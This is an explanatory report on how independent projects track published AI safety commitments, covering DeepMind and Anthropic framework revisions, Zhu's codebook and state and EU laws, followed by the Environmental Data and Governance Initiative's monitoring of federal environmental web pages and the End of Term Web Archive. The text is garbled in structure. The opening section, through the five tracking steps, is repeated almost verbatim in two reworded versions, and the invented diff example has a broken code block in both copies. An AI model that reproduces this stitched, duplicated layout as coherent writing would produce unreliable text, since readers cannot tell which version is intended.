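# Independent tracking of AI commitments: what web-monitoring projects show about doing it credibly

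## What counts as an AI commitment, and how one is tracked

An AI commitment is a published statement in which an organisation binds itself to some practice in building, testing or using artificial intelligence. Companies that develop AI models and government agencies that use AI publish many such statements, and they also revise them. For example, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how the company will test for severe risks and respond to them, contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research itself. Version 2.0 set the threshold at progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 changed this to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". DeepMind's announcement of version 3.0 described its capability levels as "sharpened", but the new wording removed both the example figure and the years against which the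 acceleration could be measured.

In *Silent Revision*, the Oxford researcher Zhu (2026) collected every public version of such documents from twelve developers and classed this change as a weakening. These thresholds determine when a developer has to add safeguards, so a vaguer threshold gives the developer more room to conclude that its model has not reached it.

### Where commitments appear and what happens to them

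Developers make their most detailed promises about severe risks in safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The first such framework appeared in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish one, and four more have since joined the pledge. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve frameworks included capability thresholds, eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve included provisions for revision.

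The Seoul pledge is a commitment made to governments. Other commitments appear in system cards, which developers publish with a particular model to report its tests, risks and safeguards, and in terms of use, which state, for example, whether a company may train on its customers' conversations. US federal agencies publish inventories of the AI systems they use, and White House budget office memos set conditions on that use.

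Most sentences in these documents are not commitments, so a tracker needs a rule for identifying the ones that are. Zhu counts a sentence if its subject is the organisation and it either uses a verb of commitment, from "must" down to "may", or describes a standing practice in the present tense, such as "We test our models for cyberattack skills". Conditional promises ("if X, we will Y") also count. Definitions, descriptions of the risks and reports of past tests, such as "we tested this model for cyberattack skills", do not.

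From one version of a policy to the next, a commitment can stay the same, be reworded without a change in meaning, be weakened or strengthened, be removed, or move to another document. DeepMind once stated that red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard) "will" lead it to update its safety cases, the written arguments that a model is safe enough. It later weakened this commitment, writing that it "may" update them if it deems that necessary. Anthropic's version 3.0 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might call for stronger safeguards. A tracker that monitors only one file will wrongly record a commitment as removed when it has moved to another document.

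Three questions about a commitment tend to run together, although each needs its own kind of evidence.

- **Did the text change?** Two dated copies settle this.
- **Did the publisher announce the change?** Here the tracker has to set the two copies beside whatever the publisher wrote about the revision.
- **Did the organisation's conduct match the text?** No comparison of documents can settle this alone. It takes test reports, release dates, accounts from staff or the findings of a regulator.

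Whether a commitment's text was weakened, whether the developer announced the change, and whether the developer kept the commitment are separate questions. Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally in version 3.0 and explained at length why, but neither the removal nor the explanation shows whether it kept the promise while it was in force. A developer can also leave a commitment's text unchanged and skip a test it requires. Zhu's headline figure, that developers left 64% of material changes unannounced on a strict count and 30% on a lenient one, covers only announcement.

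### The five steps

Tracking starts with a list of the documents to watch. The list is hard to compile because version numbers are unreliable. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with changed text, keeping the same web address or version label and adding no new identifier. Zhu built the list first from the companies' own framework pages and version histories, then from their announcements, and finally from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that stores copies of web pages. Zhu used other people's trackers only for leads on where to look.

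The tracker then captures each document, storing a copy with the time it was taken. Publishers do not always keep old versions online. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion to its main policy, has a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts. Readers can check the listed changes only if someone copied those texts before they were withdrawn.

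Critics can claim that a tracker altered its own copy of a document. The usual protection is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters, and changing a single comma produces an entirely different string. If the tracker publishes the hash on the day of capture, anyone can later recompute it from the file and confirm that the file hasn't changed. A hash cannot show that the file came from the company's website, so the tracker also needs a copy held by someone else. On web pages, a rotating banner or a date in the footer changes the hash of the whole page even when the policy stays the same, so it helps to hash the extracted text separately from the original file.

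With two captures in hand, software can produce a diff, a comparison that marks every difference between them. Here is an invented one, in which a minus sign marks a line from the older version and a plus sign its replacement:

```
- We will test every new model for cyberattack skills before we release it.
+ Before we release any new model, we will test it for cyberattack skills.
```

- We will publish the full results within 30 days of release.
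+ We may publish the full results within 30 days of release.
```

The software marks both pairs in the same way, but only the second pair shows a change in the commitment. Although the whole sentence is rearranged in the first pair, the company must still run the same test on the same models at the same time. In the second, one word has changed, and the company no longer has to share the results with anyone.

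Somebody therefore has to judge which changes are material, meaning that they alter what the commitment requires. A tracker writes a codebook, a set of rules for classifying changes, so that different readers judge alike. Zhu's codebook treats a change as material if it affects at least one of six things: the scope of the commitment, the threshold or trigger that activates it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, how much the organisation discloses, and what consequence follows from a result. It ranks the strength of an obligation in four levels, with "must" and "will" at the top, then "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "could", and finally "recommend". The invented change from "will" to "may" is a drop of two levels.

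Rules like these settle most cases but not all, and the DeepMind threshold is a difficult one. Under Zhu's codebook, an item introduced by "for example" is illustrative, and dropping it need not change the rule, so losing "(e.g. 2x)" alone might count as a rewording. The stronger reason to call the change material is that it also dropped the years 2020–2024, which were part of the rule itself. Whether the change made the threshold looser or stricter is open to some argument, because "historical rates" could mean a slower average over a longer period, which a model would reach sooner. But the change plainly removed an outsider's ability to tell when a model has reached the threshold, and I think that is enough to justify Zhu's label.

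## What counts as an AI commitment, and how one is tracked

An AI commitment is a published statement in which an organisation binds itself to some practice in building, testing or using artificial intelligence. Companies that develop AI models and government agencies that use AI publish many such statements, and they also revise them. For example, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how the company will test for severe risks and respond to them, contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.0 put the threshold at progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". When DeepMind announced version 3.0, it described the framework's capability levels as "sharpened". The new threshold was progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without the example figure or the baseline years for measuring the acceleration.

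For *Silent Revision*, the Oxford researcher Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of such documents from twelve developers and classed this change as a weakening. These thresholds determine when a developer has to add safeguards, so a vaguer threshold gives the company more room to conclude that its model has not reached it.

### Where commitments appear and what happens to them

Developers make their most detailed promises about severe risks in safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The first appeared in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish one, and four more have joined since. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nine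 of the twelve contained capability thresholds, eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve contained provisions for their own revision.

The Seoul pledge is a commitment to governments. Other commitments appear in system cards, which developers publish with a particular model to report its tests, risks and safeguards, and in terms of use, which cover, for instance, whether a company may train on its customers' conversations. Government sources include the inventories that US federal agencies publish of the AI systems they use, and the White House budget office memos that set conditions on that use.

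Many sentences in these documents are not commitments, so a tracker needs a rule for identifying those that are. Zhu counts a sentence if its subject is the organisation and it either uses a verb of commitment, from "must" down to "may", or describes a standing practice in the present tense. Conditional promises ("if X, we will Y") count. Definitions, descriptions of the risks and reports of past tests do not. For example, "We test our models for cyberattack skills" counts, but "we tested this model for cyberattack skills" does not.

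Between versions of a document, a commitment can stay the same, change only in wording, become weaker or stronger, move to another document, or disappear. DeepMind once wrote that it would update its safety cases (written arguments that a model is safe enough) through red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to defeat the safeguards. It later weakened this to say that it may update them if it deems that necessary. Anthropic's version 3.0 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might call for stronger safeguards. A tracker that watches only one file will record a move as a removal.

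Tracking a commitment involves three questions, which are best kept separate because they need different evidence. The easiest is whether the text changed, which two dated copies can settle. Finding out whether the publisher announced the change also requires comparing those copies with what the publisher wrote about the revision. Checking whether the organisation's conduct matched the text requires test reports, release dates, accounts from staff or a regulator's findings.

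Whether a commitment's text changed, whether the developer announced the change, and whether the developer kept the commitment are separate questions. In version 3.0, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally and explained at length why, but that doesn't show whether it kept the promise while it was in force. A developer can also leave the text unchanged and skip a test it promised to run. Zhu found that developers left 64% of material changes unannounced on a strict count and 30% on a lenient one, but these figures measure only announcement.

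### The five steps

Tracking starts with a list of the documents to watch. Version numbers are a poor guide for building this list. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with changed text at the same web address, or under the same version label, without adding a new identifier. Zhu built the list from the companies' own framework pages and version histories, then from their announcements, then from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that stores copies of web pages. Zhu used other people's trackers only to find places to look.

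The tracker then captures each document by saving a copy and recording the time, because publishers do not always keep old versions online. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion to its main policy, lists the changes across four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts. Readers can check that list only if somebody saved those texts before they were withdrawn.

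If a tracker holds the only copy of a page, others can claim that the tracker altered it. The usual protection is to publish a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, on the day of capture. Anyone can later recompute the hash and confirm that the file is the same one. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters, and changing a single comma produces an entirely different string. A hash cannot show that the file came from the company's website, so the tracker also needs a copy held by someone else. On web pages, a rotating banner or a date in the footer changes the hash of the whole page even when the policy stays the same. Hashing the extracted text separately avoids this problem.

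With two captures in hand, software can produce a diff, a comparison that marks every difference between them. Here is an invented one, in which a minus sign marks a line from the older version and a plus sign its replacement:

```
- We will test every new model for cyberattack skills before we release it.
+ Before we release any new model, we will test it for cyberattack skills.
```

- We will publish the full results within 30 days of release.
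+ We may publish the full results within 30 days of release.
```

In the first pair, the whole sentence is reordered, but the company still commits to running the same test on the same models at the same point. In the second pair, one changed word means the company no longer commits to sharing the results. The software marks both pairs in the same way.

Somebody therefore has to judge which changes are material, meaning that they alter what the commitment requires. A tracker writes a codebook, a set of rules for classifying changes, so that different readers judge alike. Zhu's codebook treats a change as material if it affects at least one of six things: the scope of the commitment, the threshold or trigger that activates it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, how much the organisation discloses, and what consequence follows from a result. It ranks strength in four levels, with "must"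 and "will" at the top, then "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "could", and finally "recommend". The invented change from "will" to "may" is a drop of two levels.

The DeepMind threshold is a hard case under rules like these. Under Zhu's codebook, an item introduced by "for example" is illustrative, and dropping it need not change the rule, so losing "(e.g. 2x)" might on its own count as immaterial. The stronger reason to call the change material is that it removed the years 2020–2024, which were part of the rule itself. Even the direction of the change is arguable, because "historical rates" could mean a slower average over a longer period, which would give a threshold that a model reaches sooner. But outsiders lost most of their ability to tell when a model has reached the threshold, which seems enough to justify Zhu's label.

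The tracker can then check its list of material changes against the publisher's own account, which may be a changelog (a list or description of what changed) or a redline (a marked-up copy showing every textual change). For the invented revision above, a changelog might contain the line "clarified our testing and reporting process", which points to the right part of the document but leaves out the fact that matters. Anthropic is the only one of the twelve developers that issues redlines. When Zhu traced one of its redlined revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1, the redline marked all five material changes, while the changelog and version history alone left out two. However, a redline shows every edit without picking out the ones that matter.

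The last step is to publish the finding and follow it up. Readers need to see both texts, the captures behind them, and the reason for the classification so that they can disagree with it. Zhu also keeps a public file of errors and promises to correct any classification that a developer shows to be wrong. Following up includes watching for the next revision and redoing any grade based on the old text, since that grade measures a promise the organisation no longer makes.

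### What the law requires

Safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described most risk-management initiatives as still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them legal requirements.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and to review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model, and a system card can serve as that report. The framework duties apply only to companies that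 have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to the definitions that the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The revision clause has gaps for a tracker. The statute does not define "material modification", and it requires developers to justify a change but not to list what changed. The section also does not require them to keep the superseded version online. The act is stronger on compliance. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can pursue. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI safety pledges, has already alleged breaches.

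The European Union asks companies for more detail about revisions, but most of it goes to a regulator. Measure 1.3 in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for every update to include a version number, a date and a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees such models, unredacted access to each update within five business days of its approval under the company's own governance procedures. Under Measure 10.2, companies publish a summarised version, and only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate the risks.

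The Code is also voluntary. Signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which applies whether or not the company signs. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The chairs of the safety chapter drafted it on the assumption that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under the relevant obligations, according to their statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

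New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. The revision clause in the Assembly's version of the amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), matches California's word for word, except that it spells out "thirty". The two laws differ slightly on what a framework must contain. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each listed topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, according to the State Senate's text of *Transparency requirements*. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

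Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster reported that month in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start in 2028.

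## The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative: watching US environmental web pages since 2017

US federal agencies can change their web pages with less explanation than California now asks of a large AI developer. Under the Federal Records Act, deleting a page from a government website does not count as destroying a public record. The National Archives issues guidelines on managing agency websites but cannot penalise an agency that ignores them. In *Visualizing changes to US federal environmental agency websites, 2016–2020*, Nost, Gehrke and colleagues (2021) say the most basic explanation for the changes they documented is that agencies are allowed to make them. They did the work for the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), a network of academics and volunteers that has compared old and new versions of federal environmental pages for most of the years since 2017.

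Most of the pages EDGI monitors contain information, and few contain promises, so its findings are of little use for understanding commitments. Its method is more useful for tracking AI commitments, because EDGI has had to find a few important edits among a very large number of minor ones, on sites whose owners rarely announce either kind.

### Building the list

EDGI formed in 2016, according to Salon (2025), and began monitoring websites in January 2017, the month Donald Trump first took office. Trump had denied climate change and spoken of leaving only a little environmental protection in place. Many researchers expected agencies to destroy scientific data, and volunteers rushed to copy government datasets in bulk. The data mostly survived, and EDGI's *Changing the Digital Climate*, a report on the administration's first year, found no evidence that agencies had removed climate data. It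 did find that they had removed or overhauled documents, pages and entire websites, and had changed their language.

EDGI's members came from universities and volunteer groups in the US and Canada, and a sociologist, Lindsey Dillon, chaired its steering committee. Experts within the group picked "seed" pages on the environment, climate and energy, then invited the public to suggest more. A crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, started from the seeds and went up to 50 links outward or until it reached a set limit. The list held more than 25,000 pages in 2017 and about 40,000 by 2018, most of them from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Department of Energy, NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). EDGI also made sure the Internet Archive held a copy of each page in its public collection, the Wayback Machine.

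EDGI first compared page versions with a commercial service called Versionista, and its own scripts turned the output into weekly spreadsheets for the analysts. In 2017 the group began writing its own comparison software. Paz and Gehrke explain in *How EDGI's Website Monitoring Team Uses an Open Source Tool* that the Internet Archive built this software into the Wayback Machine in 2019 as a feature called "Changes". Anyone can now use it to compare two captures of a page. EDGI has stopped maintaining *web-monitoring-processing*, one of its early toolsets, and warns that it is hard to set up elsewhere. Its current program, Scanner, uses copies that the Internet Archive downloads every day. Scanner compares a page's code on two dates and reports whether the code, the visible text or the links have changed.

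### From one deleted sentence to a published report

In April 2017 the EPA removed its climate change directory from public view and put a page called "Help finding information" in its place. On 17 October 2018 it deleted a line from that page that began "We are currently updating our website to reflect EPA's priorities" and named President Trump and the EPA's administrator, Scott Pruitt.

Each week EDGI's software showed volunteer analysts the changes on their assigned pages, and a deletion like this one arrived among hundreds of others. To reduce their workload, one contributor wrote filters that discard insignificant changes and machine-learning models that rank the rest, according to a work report published by EDGI. Under the current rules, in EDGI's *Federal Environmental Web Tracker About Page*, a change is insignificant if it is administrative or cosmetic, affects only the underlying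 code, or happens regularly, such as a new link to recent news. A filter of this kind would keep the deletion because the visible wording changed and the EPA did not regularly edit that line.

An analyst then coded the change as significant or not. EDGI's description of its first-term method defines significance broadly, as a change in access to information or a meaningful shift in how a page presents it. The deleted line contained no link or data, so nothing on the page became harder to reach. The deletion mattered because visitors had been able to read that the EPA was revising the climate material, and now they could read nothing about its future. An analyst who knew only the two captures, and not the page's history, might well have passed over it.

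When an analyst flagged a change, the whole team checked the interpretation and decided whether to write a report. EDGI writes two types of report. Content change reports cover text, links and images. Access assessment reports cover removals and overhauls, including their effects on how people reach related pages. EDGI covered the deleted line in an access assessment report titled *EPA Discontinues Updates to Climate Change Websites*, dated the end of October.

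A report that breaks news has to pass three more checks. One reviewer confirms the technical details, another checks that the description is accurate and clear, and a member of the steering committee confirms that the report supports EDGI's values. EDGI then sends the report to journalists who have signed up, usually 48 hours before publication, so they have time to investigate. The values check is normal for an advocacy group, but it gives an agency an easy reason to dismiss the result.

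The two captures prove that the sentence disappeared, but they can't establish the title's further claim about what the EPA was doing. Pruitt had resigned in July 2018, so an editor might have cut the sentence just to remove his name. EDGI's reading was still reasonable because the climate directory had by then been offline for eighteen months, though the deleted sentence added little evidence. Nost and colleagues are more careful than the title when they write that the EPA was no longer updating the pages "if it ever had been".

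EDGI's tracker lists a little over 1,000 noteworthy changes from the first Trump term. If the analysts saw even 200 changes a week for four years, they kept about one in forty, so a small change in the definition of "significant" can greatly alter the total. EDGI's current test is also looser than Zhu's test for a material change, since an edit qualifies if it affects the "focus, tone, or emphasis" of a page. That suits explanatory pages, which mostly have no rule to weaken. In a safety framework, the same test would catch many rewordings that don't change the developer's obligations.

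### Counting words across four years

The weekly reports described single pages well, but analysts could not see the overall pattern from one week's edits at a time. Nost and colleagues tried to measure it. They started with 40,378 addresses and kept pages that had a Wayback Machine capture in both the first half of 2016 and the first half of 2020, leaving out very long addresses and, where they could, news pages. This left 9,144 pages, fewer than a quarter of the list. They then used a program to count 13 terms on each page, including "climate change", "resilience" and "energy independence", ignoring menus and footers.

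EDGI chose early 2016 as its baseline because some agency staff had begun to change their wording between the election and the inauguration. For example, an EPA programme called Climate Ready Water Utilities became Creating Resilient Water Utilities. The choice was sound but hard to carry out, because EDGI drew up its list of pages in early 2017, after the change of government had begun, and few people had saved those pages a year earlier.

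Use of "climate change" fell by an estimated 38%. Many of the losses came from pages the EPA had taken down, especially in its climate directory, so the figure includes both deleted and reworded pages. The sample also leans towards change, because EDGI chose pages its members thought worth watching and terms that had changed most often in its earlier reports. A random sample of federal pages might well show a smaller fall, and Nost and colleagues do not claim to describe the whole federal web.

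Their second finding, according to the abstract, is that the administration removed access to "as much as 20%" of the EPA's website. The figure comes from a map of the links among 2,478 EPA pages. By the summer of 2020, 20.25% of those pages no longer had a link from any other page in the sample, though people could still reach any that remained online through a search engine or by entering the address. The EPA removed 22,023 links among the sampled pages, 24.4% of those present in 2016, and added 26,368. Many of the added links led to two pages, on open government and privacy, because the agency had put links to them in the menu at the bottom of every page.

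Cabinet-level agencies, a group that includes the EPA in this study, cut climate terms more than other agencies did and used "energy independence" more. This pattern held across several terms. The claim about prominent pages is less well supported. According to the abstract, agencies made more changes to highly visible pages, but according to the results and conclusion, "climate change" fell more on deeper pages, those with three or more subdirectories in the address. The EPA cut the term mostly from deeper pages, by deleting whole sections, while the Departments of Agriculture and Energy and the Forest Service cut it more from pages near the top. Use of "resilience" did increase more on visible pages.

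Some of the counts have little to do with policy. Use of "hydraulic fracturing" declined on Cabinet-level sites largely because the EPA relabelled a list of links, changing "Hydraulic Fracturing Study Fact Sheets" to "Fact Sheets", for example. The Federal Register, where agencies publish proposed rules, used "climate change" more in 2020 than in 2016, partly because agencies have to mention climate change in a notice repealing a climate rule. Nost and colleagues cite the relabelled links as a reason to check calculated changes by hand.

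### Later tests of the same data

To examine whether the public lost anything when words disappeared from the pages, Frew, Nelson and Weigle (2024), in *Retrogressive document manipulation of US federal environmental websites*, matched EDGI's record of changes with a public dataset of real search queries from 2017 to 2020. In 2020 the pages contained fewer of the words people had searched for than they had in 2016. Pages that match fewer of the words in a query are harder to retrieve, so the result supports EDGI's claim that the information had become less accessible, which until then had rested on anecdote. The result doesn't establish how many readers the pages lost, because search engines weigh much besides matching words.

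For *Temporally Extending Existing Web Archive Collections for Longitudinal Analysis* (2025), the same three researchers then extended EDGI's collection back to 2008 to find out where the deleted words had come from. They found 1,220 pages with captures from 2008, 2016 and 2020. On 87% of the pages where the Trump administration had deleted terms, the Obama administration had added them. A tracker that starts from a single baseline, such as 2016, would accurately record the deletions but miss that they mostly reversed the previous administration's additions.

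The extension also showed that the changes varied across agencies. Seventeen of the 30 agencies, including NASA and the Department of Energy, had no pattern of repeatedly deleting the same terms across their sites. Where such patterns existed, they more often involved terms about regulation than terms about climate. Frew and colleagues also searched for relevant pages that EDGI's list had missed. Automated searching missed some of these pages, and they found the rest by repeatedly checking its results by hand.

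### The pause and the relaunch

EDGI stopped monitoring in 2022. Its summary of this work, *Website Governance*, gives the dates but no reason. During the Biden administration, EDGI pressed agencies to adopt rules that would protect public information and helped people write comments on proposed regulations. A similar monitor, the Web Integrity Project, had already shut down in January 2020, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *Farewell and Thanks from the Web Integrity Project* (2020). EDGI's public tracker has one tab for each Trump administration and none for Biden's, so readers cannot use it to compare the edits made under Trump with those an ordinary change of government produces.

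EDGI prepared for its relaunch in the second half of 2024, before the new administration took office. It chose about 6,000 pages, mostly on climate change and environmental justice, rebuilt its software and put together a new monitoring team, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). This time it had a fixed list and a baseline before the first edits. Two members, Alejandro Paz and Steven Gentry, did most of the work of converting the group's internal records from the first term into a public dataset, and in March 2025 EDGI began publishing regular updates to its *Federal Environmental Web Tracker*. Each entry gives the two dates, the agency and the address, records whether access or content changed, and includes an analyst's description. Readers can check an entry through its links to the page's code before and after the change and to the Wayback Machine's comparison.

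In the first 100 days of Trump's second term, EDGI recorded 632 important changes, up from 371 in the same period of 2017. It was watching 4,429 pages in 2025, down from more than 25,000 in 2017, according to Michigan Public's *Far more environmental data is being deleted in Trump's second term* (2025), an NPR story. The raw totals are a safer comparison than the rates per 100 pages (about 14 in 2025 and fewer than two in 2017), because the shorter list concentrated on the subjects most likely to attract edits. If the analysts applied the same standard in both years, the totals if anything understate the increase, since the analysts could have missed changes on the many pages they no longer watched.

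The tracker's entries vary widely in importance. In February 2025 it listed the removal of an aviation fuel grants page twice, a week apart, with the same description. Another entry records that the error message on a page from a different aviation programme changed from "Forbidden" to "Page Not Found", although visitors could not open the page either way. A third records the disappearance of a box about a legal settlement over the train derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, and then notes that the EPA had apparently moved the material to a separate page. The tracker also includes additions and restorations. The EPA's Drinking Water Tools page, for example, came back online after returning errors since at least December 2024, before Trump took office. These entries don't make the tracker unreliable, because the analysts' notes are candid and readers can check the captures, but its total of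 "important changes" is not a count of deletions.

In 2025 EDGI monitored more than 5,000 pages and catalogued over 900 important changes (EDGI, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). Roughly two-thirds of the changes came in the first 100 days, so a tracker that started in May would have missed most of them.

Some of the pages removed in 2026 had direct practical use. On 13 March the EPA took down several pages about the dangers of ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic gas used to sterilise medical supplies, on the same day it proposed a weaker rule for the chemical. In April it deleted its main page on Hurricane Helene and everything else about the storm except news releases. EDGI's *Information About Historic Hurricanes Removed From EPA's Website* covers both cases. In September the EPA's site on climate change research disappeared. EDGI's *EPA's Website on Climate Change Research Goes Dark* (2026) compares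 captures from 8 and 10 September, which narrows the removal to about two days. It was published on 6 October, nearly four weeks later.

### Labour and motive

That delay reflects the limits of volunteer time. EDGI's tracker page lists twelve current members of the monitoring team, some of them professors and librarians with other jobs, for about 5,000 web addresses. The team has grown and shrunk with politics. In 2025, after a period with no regular monitoring, EDGI took on more new volunteers than in any year since 2017. A tracker of AI companies could face the same difficulty if people lose interest between scandals. But it would have far less to read, with twelve safety frameworks instead of 5,000 web pages, so a small paid staff could read every change.

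With a fixed list, EDGI can detect the removal of a listed page with near certainty, but it can miss the removal of an unlisted one entirely. A fixed list also leaves out new pages. Nost and colleagues note that their paired sample understated the spread of "unconventional oil" and "energy independence" because those terms appeared often on pages that the Trump administration had created after 2016. Unless someone keeps adding pages to the list and records the date of each addition, the totals for different years won't be comparable.

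The motive for a change is even harder to establish. Some agencies stated it outright in 2025. When FEMA, the federal disaster agency, took down a flood grants page, EDGI found hidden text saying that the site "is being updated to comply with President Trump's Executive Orders". Agencies usually leave no such note. Nost and colleagues argue that political appointees do not order every edit, and cite a 2018 survey in which 31% of EPA respondents agreed that they avoided working on climate change or using the term. Some staff may also rename a programme in neutral language to keep it alive. A diff looks the same in all of these cases. EDGI helps to separate evidence from interpretation by recording the change and the analyst's summary in different fields, though its reports and blog posts often combine the two.

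### Agency responses and restored pages

The National Park Service case is the clearest example of the risk of drawing conclusions early. In 2017 the service removed the climate action plans of 92 national parks from its website, which alarmed scientists and campaigners. It later restored the plans after updating them to meet accessibility requirements.

Other restorations followed a change of administration. In March 2021, under President Biden, the EPA put its climate change page back online after about four years, and its administrator, Michael Regan, announced that climate facts were back where they belonged, according to a Verge story reproduced on thevergetoday.pages.dev. EDGI found that agencies restored several other deleted resources in Biden's first year. EDGI's records preserved what had been there, but these events don't show that monitoring caused the return, since a new administration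 with opposite views would have wanted the pages back anyway.

Some pages taken down in 2025 returned within weeks, but with changes. The Department of Transportation restored its "Priorities" page without "Equity" and "Climate and Sustainability". An EPA page of air quality resources for teachers came back after two weeks without its environmental justice heading. A tracker that records only whether a page exists would have marked both as restored.

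There is little evidence that being watched deters agencies from changing their web pages. During the first term, an EPA employee told a reporter that "No one is willing to touch the website" because staff feared news stories about the changes. Nost and colleagues call this anecdotal, and the second term's totals suggest that any such fear did not last. When NPR asked about EDGI's 2025 findings, White House spokesperson Taylor Rogers did not dispute them and wrote that agencies were "refocusing on their core missions and shifting away from ideological activism". By then the administration was openly defending the edits, so exposing them was less of a threat.

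The EPA had also kept its own web archive. In October 2026, *The EPA is quietly killing its web archive* (Santarsiero, 2026) reported that the agency had scheduled tens of thousands of the archive's documents for removal, including records of the first Trump administration's climate deletions. Once they are removed, anyone who relied on the agency to preserve past versions of its pages will need copies made by someone else.

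## The End of Term Web Archive and the data-rescue volunteers: copying government sites in bulk

The End of Term Web Archive, a partnership of libraries and nonprofits that copies US federal websites at the end of each presidential term, has one of the largest collections of old federal web pages, including the EPA's. The partners try to copy every federal site they can find and leave it to others to read the copies, whereas EDGI follows a few thousand pages and has volunteers read the changes.

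### Five crawls since 2008

The National Archives crawled federal sites in 2000 and 2004. In 2008 it announced that it would not crawl them during that year's transition, so a group of libraries set up the project, according to Wikipedia's *End of Term Web Archive*. The partners have run a crawl in every presidential election year since.

The National Archives' *Announcing the 2024 End of Term Web Archive Initiative* (2024) listed six partners, including three federal bodies: the National Archives itself, the Library of Congress and the Government Publishing Office. The End of Term Web Archive now lists all three as previous partners. It says the Library of Congress left in mid-2024 but gives no reason. It lists nine partners for the 2024 crawl, including the Internet Archive, Stanford, the University of North Texas and EDGI, and none is a federal body.

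Like EDGI's crawler, the End of Term crawl starts from seed addresses. The partners take a base list of domains from a federal agency and from earlier crawls, then ask the public to nominate more, according to the Federal Depository Library Program's *End of Term Presidential Web Archive 2024*. In 2024 the Common Crawl Foundation, a nonprofit that keeps an open archive of the web, added the federal .gov and .mil hostnames it had found that summer. Each list in the End of Term Web Archive's *End of Term 2024 Seed Lists* has a note on its origin, so anyone can check whether the partners had listed a site that is missing from the archive.

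When the End of Term Web Archive published the lists, it explained that the Internet Archive would crawl the whole list from October 2024 and again after the inauguration, while librarians and researchers would choose particular sites for deeper or more frequent crawls.

In February 2025, with the work two-thirds complete, the partners had collected more than 500 terabytes and 100 million unique pages, according to the Internet Archive's *Update on the 2024/2025 End of Term Web Archive* (2025). *End of Term 2024 Dataset* (Alam and Phillips, 2026) puts the finished collection at 2.29 petabytes (2,290 terabytes) compressed, over four times the February figure. Archive Team, a volunteer collective that joined in 2024, contributed more data than any other partner, which may account for much of the difference. All the earlier crawls together came to a little over 500 terabytes.

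The crawlers save pages in a standard format, WARC, which stores the server's response with the page's address and the time of capture. Readers can view the pages through the Wayback Machine, and anyone can download the whole collection.

### DataRefuge and the data that crawlers miss

Crawlers find pages by following links, but many federal datasets sit in databases that return results only when a visitor fills in a form or adjusts a map. A crawler may therefore copy the page around the data and miss the data. Webrecorder, one of the 2024 partners, specialises in interactive sites and hosts working copies of several, including those of the EPA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

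Eight years earlier, volunteers had tackled the same problem by hand. Late in 2016, scholars at the University of Pennsylvania started DataRefuge to copy federal climate and environmental data. In SPARC's *Penn Data Refuge Project*, Bethany Wiggin, one of the organisers, described it as an attempt "to create an insurance policy". Under the guidance in the Penn Program in Environmental Humanities' *FAQs*, volunteers at local events left the End of Term project to copy whatever a crawler could. They downloaded the rest themselves and stored it at their own institutions or in a repository the Penn team had built.

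The second job took far more work. In two days in January 2017, volunteers at the Penn Program in Environmental Humanities' *Data Rescue Philly* found 3,692 seeds on the websites of NOAA, the federal ocean and weather agency, but packaged only 17 datasets, about 15 gigabytes. Submitting a seed takes moments, but a volunteer has to work out how each dataset is organised before downloading and describing it.

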